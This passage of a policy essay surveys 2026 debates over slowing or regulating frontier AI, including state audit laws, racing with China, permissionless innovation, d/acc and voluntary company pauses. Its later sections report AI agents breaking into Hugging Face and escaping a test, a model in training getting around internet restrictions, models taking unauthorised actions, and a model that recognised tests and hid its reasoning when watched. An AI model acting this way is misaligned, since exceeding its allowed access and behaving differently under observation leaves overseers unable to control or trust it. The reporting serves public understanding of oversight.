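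Governments without good tools also intervene. IFP reports that New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres and that fourteen states are considering moratoriums. These measures are blunt because they limit useful AI along with dangerous research. They give some support to Winter and Bullock's claim that unprepared governments regulate badly. But many residents oppose data centres because of their local effects, and better government testing of AI models wouldn't have addressed those complaints.

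### Who consents to a flexible rule?

Under an if-then law, legislators approve a response to something that hasn't happened. Years later, officials decide whether the trigger has occurred, perhaps using definitions they have rewritten since the vote. People who object to the result can't vote those officials out.

Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control are often in tension. An agency that can skip public consultation can act faster, but people lose a chance to object. They would narrow the powers agencies receive and have Congress and the White House supervise the agencies. They also argue that a lack of preparation could lead to something much less democratic, such as the secretive, government-run crash programme to build AGI that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts.

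Congress could also pass a more specific law and accept that it will need updating, so the comparison with a crash programme doesn't settle the matter. New York's experience shows how hard the choice is. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the first version of the RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity". The amended law follows California's more closely, but it also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

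White House supervision may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A reader commenting on Bullock's article wrote that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A president with that power can correct an overzealous agency, but can also use the agency against a company he dislikes. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger. Besides setting time limits on the agency's orders, lawmakers could require it to publish its evidence when it invokes a trigger.

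### What audits cost

The claim that safety needn't slow innovation is easiest to believe for reporting, since companies already write most of the documents. Winter and Bullock concede that some safety measures do slow innovation. They count audits among the measures that have little effect on it, though they say audits are a heavier burden than reporting.

Illinois will be the first test. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and require the work to be done on its premises. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report.

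An annual audit of this kind doesn't delay any particular release, so the main direct burdens should be fees, staff time and the risk of a leak. The requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. However, Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

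TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. Lawmakers still moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

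The Illinois audit is cheap partly because it checks only whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own published framework. Winter and Bullock also want auditors to judge whether a company's safety policies are adequate, which is much harder. If that judgement could stop a release, a cautious auditor could delay it by months, and a careless one could approve a dangerous model. At present a company could pass its audit by following a weak plan. If it failed to comply, the largest fine would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

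### How would a government know when to act?

Winter and Bullock say that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and "dire risks to public safety are manifesting". They don't say what evidence would show that these conditions have been met. Waiting for visible harm would also contradict their assumption that governments need years to prepare.

IFP comes closer to an answer by asking for thresholds to be set in advance, but it leaves CAISI to choose them. It also said it wasn't arguing that the automation of AI research already justified carrying out such a plan. Anthropic has since said that it met its own threshold for AI accelerating AI research. None of the three state laws imposes a new duty when a company crosses that threshold.

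A useful trigger must leave enough time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks of a certain length, and that the length it can manage doubles every 3.6 months, as press accounts of METR's latest update suggest. A government that needs a year to respond would have to act when AI could manage tasks only a tenth as long. If it could respond in six months, it could wait until AI reached about a third of the dangerous length. The longer it can wait, the more it will know and the less likely it is to restrict AI unnecessarily. This is a good argument for building the capacity to respond quickly, but only if the government builds it in time.

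The existing timetables aren't encouraging. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, 18 months after the governor's signature and two months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If the shortest forecasts are right, CAISI is unlikely to be fully staffed in time, and better ways to verify an agreement with China probably won't be ready.

Some of the programme could still happen within months. Congress could require reports on models that companies use for AI research, CAISI could publish a first set of thresholds, and companies could let in the evaluators they have promised to accept. Officials could then recognise some dangers sooner. They would still need a law to stop a company that ignored them, and under radical optionality Congress would wait to pass one until the need was clear.

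## The case for getting there first

The fourth camp starts from the fact that an American law can slow an American company but has no force in China. Its members think the first country or alliance to reach AGI will soon have superintelligence and will set the terms for everyone else, so democracies have to lead. Many also worry about losing control of AI, and they argue that only a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful.

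### What the winner would gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, gave the first full statement of this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Lawfare noted that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The main chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a year or two in AI might then matter as much as a lead of decades does now.

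Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The two armies were of similar size, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects that a country with superintelligence could even find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is less certain of this but doubts that nuclear deterrence would be reliable.

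The Gulf War shows what a 20-year lead can do, but it doesn't show that one extra year of AI research would produce such a lead. Armies would still have to build and test the new weapons. Winning a battle also doesn't guarantee control afterwards. The United States defeated Iraq's army again in 2003 and then fought an insurgency for years.

Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracies resembles the argument for keeping options open. He writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. If a dictator used AI to lock in his rule, he might never have to correct his mistakes.

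He doesn't expect a treaty to prevent this, because a country that cheated could gain everything if a few months' lead in AI is decisive. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, neither could gain much by cheating, because each kept thousands of weapons.

Amodei calls his version of the strategy the "entente". As *The Hopium Wars* quotes him, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", partly by securing its supply chain. According to Fudan University, he proposed in June 2026 that the United States and its allies share critical AI supplies, tighten chip controls and coordinate their handling of AI risks. He has compared a country with AI fighting one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, The Decoder reports.

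### A lead as time to spend

A developer that is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for six months to make its model safer and still be six months ahead when it starts again. If it had no lead, its rival would pass it during the pause. A country that loses its lead therefore also loses the option to pause without falling behind.

Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He imagines the United States delaying for six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or moving a large share of its chips to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would make this possible, but that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly race ahead. Amodei similarly wants chip controls to give democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully, so his support for pacing and for an American lead are parts of the same plan.

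How much time a developer has depends on which rival it fears. The gap between the leading US companies appears to be short. Amodei wrote in January that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released new frontier models this autumn. Release dates are weak evidence, though, because they show when a company chose to sell a model rather than when it finished one.

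Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the US lead over China is "at least several months", but calls such estimates uncertain. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the gap was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Neither figure is independent, because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for chip controls. Companies in both countries also keep some of their best models private, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than it appears.

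The gap between closed and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, matters most for misuse. Once an open-weight model catches up, terrorists and small states can have the same abilities without training a model themselves. If Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, this gap must be at least as long as the gap with China. It will be longer if, as Anthropic believes, those companies have started to keep their best models to themselves. This conclusion is inferred from the figures for the gap with China, so it is no more reliable than they are.

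All these gaps measure how far behind a rival has been, not how quickly it will catch up. If a rival doubled its speed, as METR estimates that Anthropic has, it could close a twelve-month gap during a six-month pause. The table assumes that the leader wants to be three months ahead when it restarts.

| Lead at the start | Where the figure comes from | Longest pause if the rival keeps its recent pace | Longest pause if the rival moves twice as fast |
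|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Invented, for two US companies | None | None |
| 6 months | Amodei on the US lead over China, lower figure | 3 months | None |
| 12 months | Amodei's higher figure, and the low end of Anthropic's target | 9 months | 3 months |
| 24 months | The high end of Anthropic's target | 21 months | 9 months |

A rival might also slow down during a pause. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

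US companies are also close behind one another, so if one pauses for six months, another will probably overtake it long before a Chinese company does. The United States can use its lead over China to take more time only if all its frontier developers slow down together, which is why Amodei wants a common legal framework and Aschenbrenner expects a single national project.

### Keeping chips and models from rivals

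Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by limiting China's access to compute. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Amodei expects the most important years of AI development to come while China is still several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers.

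China is only months behind, which is surprising given how few advanced chips it has. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, loopholes in the controls and distillation. But the small gap could also mean that chips matter less than Anthropic believes. This question arose in early 2025, when the models of China's DeepSeek came close in some respects to the best American ones at lower cost. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls more important. Anthropic later argued that better methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that researchers need compute to discover those methods.

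Supporters of an American lead disagree about how well the controls can work. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's existing manufacturing methods were good enough to make AI chips, and that China might be able to supply electricity to huge data centres faster than the United States. Anthropic says China still can't make enough good chips, because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines and can't produce high-bandwidth memory at scale. Critics say the controls encourage China to build its own industry, but Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on this before the controls began.

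American policy has moved the other way. In January 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which Amodei compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic had earlier opposed sales of even the weaker H20, arguing in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that no Chinese-made chip matched its memory bandwidth.

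Several bills in Congress would tighten export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, which would make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chip-making equipment.

These bills mainly cover hardware that crosses a border, but a Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to this remote use. Amodei also worries that governments hosting large data centres could seize them, though he considers this a smaller danger than China's own AI development.

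None of this helps much if a rival steals the weights of an automated AI researcher, because the rival could start improving it at once. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection of weights and regular attempts by testers to break in. Aschenbrenner would also protect research methods, because he thinks someone could explain the most valuable ones in an hour-long call. His proposals include extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave, which would make an AI company much more like a weapons laboratory.

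### A national project with pause procedures

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might remain nominally private, like the firms that build military aircraft, while their best researchers work together at a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks no private company could protect superintelligence or use it responsibly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

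The forecast had not come true by May 2026, although Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found no merger of the companies, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies.

A government project could still race carelessly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to create one, but describes how such a project could stop itself. The project would define in advance which capabilities were too dangerous to develop further without effective safeguards. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by telling one designated person, who would be kept away from the model so that the model couldn't manipulate them. Within an hour, the staff member might have to justify the decision to the teams that monitor compliance and risk. A longer pause would need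 approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate stop.

The board would have to approve each model at several points:

- before pretraining starts
- after pretraining, before further training
- before staff use the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute

Each time, the developers would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptably low. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

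A single project has a clear advantage over separate companies because it could apply the same safety limits to all American development. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, has allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less careful competitor gets ahead. A single project would still face foreign competition, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to track rivals, develop ways to verify an international agreement, and be willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it can't do so safely.

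### Would racing shorten the lead?

Aschenbrenner expects China to make a full effort to build AGI once it sees how fast the United States is moving. If he is right, an American rush could create the competitor it was meant to beat. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay makes this more likely by treating AI as a question of national survival. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

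The value of a lead depends on how a country gets it. Suppose the United States brings AGI forward from 2030 to 2028 so that it is a year ahead of China. It gains a year to work on safety but loses two years of preparation. Chip controls avoid this trade-off because they slow China without requiring American companies to go faster. This is why Amodei could tell ChinaTalk that fear of a race and support for export controls "aren't really opposed". But China may see the controls as an attack and take more risks to catch up.

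A leader might also refuse to slow down and give up some of its lead. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, as Aschenbrenner believes, a government that agrees with him will be afraid to give up even one month. It won't know exactly how close its rivals are, and its intelligence agencies will probably warn it about the worst case. Rules like Hastings-Woodhouse's would help, since the project would have agreed on them before the pressure was greatest. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model shows that a leading company can hold back briefly, but not that a government would do so for a year.

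Supporters reply that a close race would leave even less room for caution. That is a good reason to prefer a long lead to a short one, but it doesn't show that any achievable lead is long enough. A 24-month lead could cover the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, but it would be of little use if safe superintelligence takes decades of research, as MIRI believes it might.

### What the winner might do with the power

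A single project would put the most powerful technology in the world under one chain of command. Aschenbrenner prefers that to leaving the technology with company executives, who he thinks might gain the power to overthrow the government. He trusts that a president would be restrained by the courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders.

Amodei is more worried, because those restraints work partly because rulers need many people to cooperate, and AI could let a handful of people run an army or a surveillance system. He would ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay also published in Current Affairs, rejects dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It cites the Trump administration's use of force abroad and warns that an arms race, from which Anthropic would profit, could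 end in a world war.

A rival that expected to lose permanently would also have a reason to sabotage American data centres. Aschenbrenner would try to prevent this by offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. The timing would be very difficult, because China's reason to attack would be strongest just as the American victory became clear. China would also have to trust a country that would soon be powerful enough to break its promise.

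## The case against restricting development

The camps described so far all want governments to be able to restrict AI developers, whether all of them, only the fastest or only China's. The fifth camp opposes new limits on who may build AI and how fast. Its members also want to keep the future open, but the permanent mistake they fear is giving governments this power. A government that can decide which AI people may build can pick one future for everyone, and it may never give up that power. They would rather have many developers, openly published models and courts that punish actual harm.

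### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has campaigned for over three decades for what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that people shouldn't need approval before they create something new. In the institute's *Weekend Interview* he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. As Winter and Bullock describe his position, government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

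One argument against restricting development is that experts are bad at forecasting technology, so lawmakers who write rules in advance tend to regulate the wrong things. Winter and Bullock, who reject Thierer's conclusion, give an example. For more than a decade, forecasters kept predicting that solar power would level off or shrink, while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year, a rate that produces more than ninefold growth in ten years. If many developers are free to experiment, people can find out which uses of AI work without an official having to guess.

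The other argument is that regulators have a reason to be too strict, because they get blamed for only one kind of mistake. If an agency approves a medicine that kills people, their families can sue and newspapers will name the agency, but nobody can identify the people who die because it blocked a medicine that would have saved just as many.

Both arguments have some force, but the solar forecasters' mistake was to underestimate how much would change. If people can't predict what AI will do, they also have no basis for predicting that it will be safe.

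According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued similarly against the proposed six-month pause. They accepted rules for particular applications but thought it would be a serious mistake to stop work on the underlying capabilities, as Thierer (2023) recounts in *On Pausing AI*. However, laws against specific abuses mostly work through courts after the harm has happened, so they can't help with a disaster that leaves no functioning courts.

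Thierer also told a House committee that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation", and that more than 1,000 AI-related bills now threatened to do the same in the United States. Regulation is only one possible cause of the European sector's weakness, though, because European start-ups also have less venture capital and sell into markets divided by language.

Some Democrats share part of this view. Sam Liccardo, a congressman from California, opposed Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centres. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026), he argued that no amount of regulation will stop AI development, and that slowing down would let China write the rules. He still wanted Congress to respond to job losses.

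### What nuclear power shows

Winter and Bullock claim that overregulating nuclear power caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. The usual argument for this is that strict rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead.

Coal is far deadlier than nuclear power. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. There is also decent evidence that closing reactors leads to more deaths. Germany sped up its closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and coal plants made up much of the shortfall. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

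But Germany closed working reactors by political decision, which is different from regulating new ones too strictly. It is much less certain how many more reactors other countries would have built under lighter rules. American utilities also cancelled plants in the 1970s and 1980s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing was expensive. Some of the rules probably prevented accidents, and another bad accident might have turned the public against nuclear power even sooner. Hundreds of thousands of deaths is therefore only a plausible guess at the effect of regulation.

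The comparison between nuclear power and AI has further problems. Coal plants were already killing people, so researchers could estimate how many more people would die if a reactor wasn't built. Nobody knows how many lives a more capable AI model would save, or how many of those lives doctors could save by making better use of existing models. The rest of the world survived even the Chernobyl accident and could learn from it. A reactor also can't copy itself or design a better reactor.

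Nuclear construction slumped for decades, while Amodei's proposed wait would last three months at most. The nuclear example is therefore a much better argument against MIRI's long halt than against Amodei's wait.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They base their argument on this view rather than on a general distrust of regulators. Their thesis is a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how people should treat it.

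*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations learn to use them. Narayanan's slides of the same title give the example of language models, which companies built into code editors that individuals now use to create simple apps. A better model speeds up only the start of this process. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

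Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators careful. If this pattern holds, society will have time to correct its mistakes without a pause in development.

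Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI mainly where they deploy it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but email providers sometimes can, because they see who sent it and to how many people. So Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of the defences where AI is deployed instead of relying on the model to refuse.

Some opponents of restricting development favor resilience, which means making society better able to absorb shocks it can't predict, over nonproliferation, which means limiting who may build or have powerful AI. If a few licensed companies hold all the best models, everyone depends on those companies' security, and outsiders have fewer chances to study the models and prepare. Resilience is also useful in more possible futures than nonproliferation is, although it fails badly in one.

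| If it turns out that | Limits on who may build | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly and people keep control | Delay benefits and prevent little harm | Reduces ordinary accidents and misuse |
| Dangerous models leak, or rivals copy them | Help only until the models spread | Reduces the damage |
| One system can overcome every defence | Might prevent anyone from building it | Fails |

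Someone who thinks the last case has a one-in-a-million chance of happening should choose resilience, but at one in ten they probably shouldn't rely on it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, but choosing not to limit development also means judging the last case unlikely.

The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* complains that some readers came round to its thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing. It argues that one product shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. This is fair, and it means that one impressive model shouldn't refute the thesis either. It also makes the thesis hard to test before AI has had years to spread.

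*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised a more serious difficulty on 22 November. According to VOA, he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a gap will open, because people will also use AI to improve their own abilities.

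### Building the defences faster

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He complained that too many plans, both from people who want to speed AI up and from people who fear it, give a small group "extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained.

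Buterin's alternative to restricting development is to speed up technologies that protect people. In *The d/acc Vision*, Buterin (2024) spoke at a one-day event whose themes included biological defence, computer security and tools that help the public work out what is true. Better vaccines and air filters would make an engineered virus less dangerous, whoever made it. Software that programmers have proved free of certain flaws would give hackers less to attack. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide which developers deserve trust, and most of this work would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

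The plan depends on defence keeping up with attack. A reader commenting on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an 80,000 Hours interview, objects that attackers already have a huge advantage in physical warfare if nuclear weapons count. Attackers may also need only one weak spot, while defenders have to protect everything.

Keeping power dispersed has a similar drawback, because adding developers raises both the chance that one makes a discovery that benefits everybody and the chance that one causes a disaster that harms everybody. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a cure for some disease. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent, which is a strong reason to let all ten try. But if each also has an independent 2 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does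 so is about 18 percent.

Open models let outsiders study AI and prevent any company or government from switching it off for everyone else, but a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading models are nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models are more competitive than ever.

Buterin (2025) takes the danger seriously. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes starting with legal liability for harm. If that looked too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Under his proposal, industrial-scale AI chips would need a signed authorisation every week from three international bodies to keep running. The same authorisation would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't favour one country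 or company by stopping only some of them.

Buterin's proposal is close to creating a way to slow or stop AI before deciding whether to use it, and it goes further than others in the fifth camp would. It also limits the abuse he fears most, but three bodies that could switch off most of the world's AI would still have a great deal of power.

### The White House and Nvidia

President Trump shares the camp's dislike of restrictions, mainly because of China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully. According to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool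 reports, quotes "robust regulation" instead. That wording would extend his opposition beyond international rules to strong domestic ones. IANS found no new order or bill accompanying the remarks.

Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). At home, his administration wants a single federal framework. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, supports this instead of fifty competing sets of state rules, but thinks the plan leaves important gaps.

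The administration does accept some limits besides its chip controls on China. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement included this.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned on 12 November, argued bluntly for developing AI quickly. In September he told CBS News that companies should go "as fast as we can" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He added that they should never release unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He has called speed versus safety a false choice, and Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments* reports that he thinks gloomy talk discourages investment that could make AI safer.

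Huang put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that the AI companies themselves don't claim that. Huang had given a more moderate answer shortly before, on 14 September, the day Trump phoned him on stage to attack calls for a slowdown. Huang said then that a company that felt it was losing control could slow or pause its own work without waiting for the government, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*.

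Huang was running a company that profits directly from faster AI development. Days after he left, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $116 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. MIRI's treaty could destroy much of the market for Nvidia's best chips. Huang has in turn suggested that fear of AI could help some companies get regulations that favor them, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports. Commercial interests are a good reason to discount a confident "zero" given without a calculation, though they don't settle who is right.

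### How the case stands up to 2026

Adoption has been faster than the word "normal" might suggest. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88 percent of organisations use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a chatbot differs from reorganising work around it. They cited 2024 estimates that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours. By this measure, work can change slowly even when many people use AI. Naam's finding that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks is consistent with this.

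AI research is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with their theory, since better methods can arrive quickly while their use spreads slowly. But AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or banks. If a model speeds up AI research, its developer can use it the same week, without a regulator's supervision. A self-sustaining loop would need only a handful of companies to adopt such models, and these companies are unusually eager to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow experiments and a shortage of real-world data will still limit research, and METR's evidence doesn't show that they are wrong. If they are, the slow spread of AI elsewhere would protect society much less than they expect.

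The incidents at OpenAI present a different problem because they happened before release. Huang would separate faults that engineers can observe, reproduce and fix from theories about the end of civilisation. According to Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, he wants more testing, independent evaluation and layers of monitoring, and says companies can apply safety checks before a product reaches users. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so checks before release and controls on how customers use a product would both have come too late.

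Supporters of resilience can still point out that people discovered the attack, investigated it and kept control, much as they do after other security failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend giving AI systems no more access than a task requires, which is the kind of protection that failed in July and that engineers can improve. Thierer's rule, however, makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats. After the attack on Hugging Face, a law requiring secure testing and prompt reports of escapes would seem to qualify for that exception.

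## Can companies hold back without a law?

Jensen Huang argued against regulation partly by claiming that a company losing control of its AI could slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down voluntarily more than once in 2026, but neither thinks this is enough. OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

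### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI slowed down in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that the then-unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

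The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but didn't establish that Astra was safe. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

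In September a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI abandoned that model and then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The run had not shut down automatically as expected, and staff had stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

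OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October and announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI put the length at 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident, but OpenAI paused its other work only afterwards, so the wider pause was probably shorter. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, and said they hadn't verified the company's fixes for those.

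On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held it back from February to June because of its dangers, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches).

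In the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria are better than a fixed end date because they tie the end of a pause to results, although Anthropic set these itself.

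Anthropic says it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. No incident prompted the delay. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

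| Delay | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who could check | Cost the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | General release | Releases of other models | February to June | Anyone | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Smaller runs | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | "Great cost", with no total |
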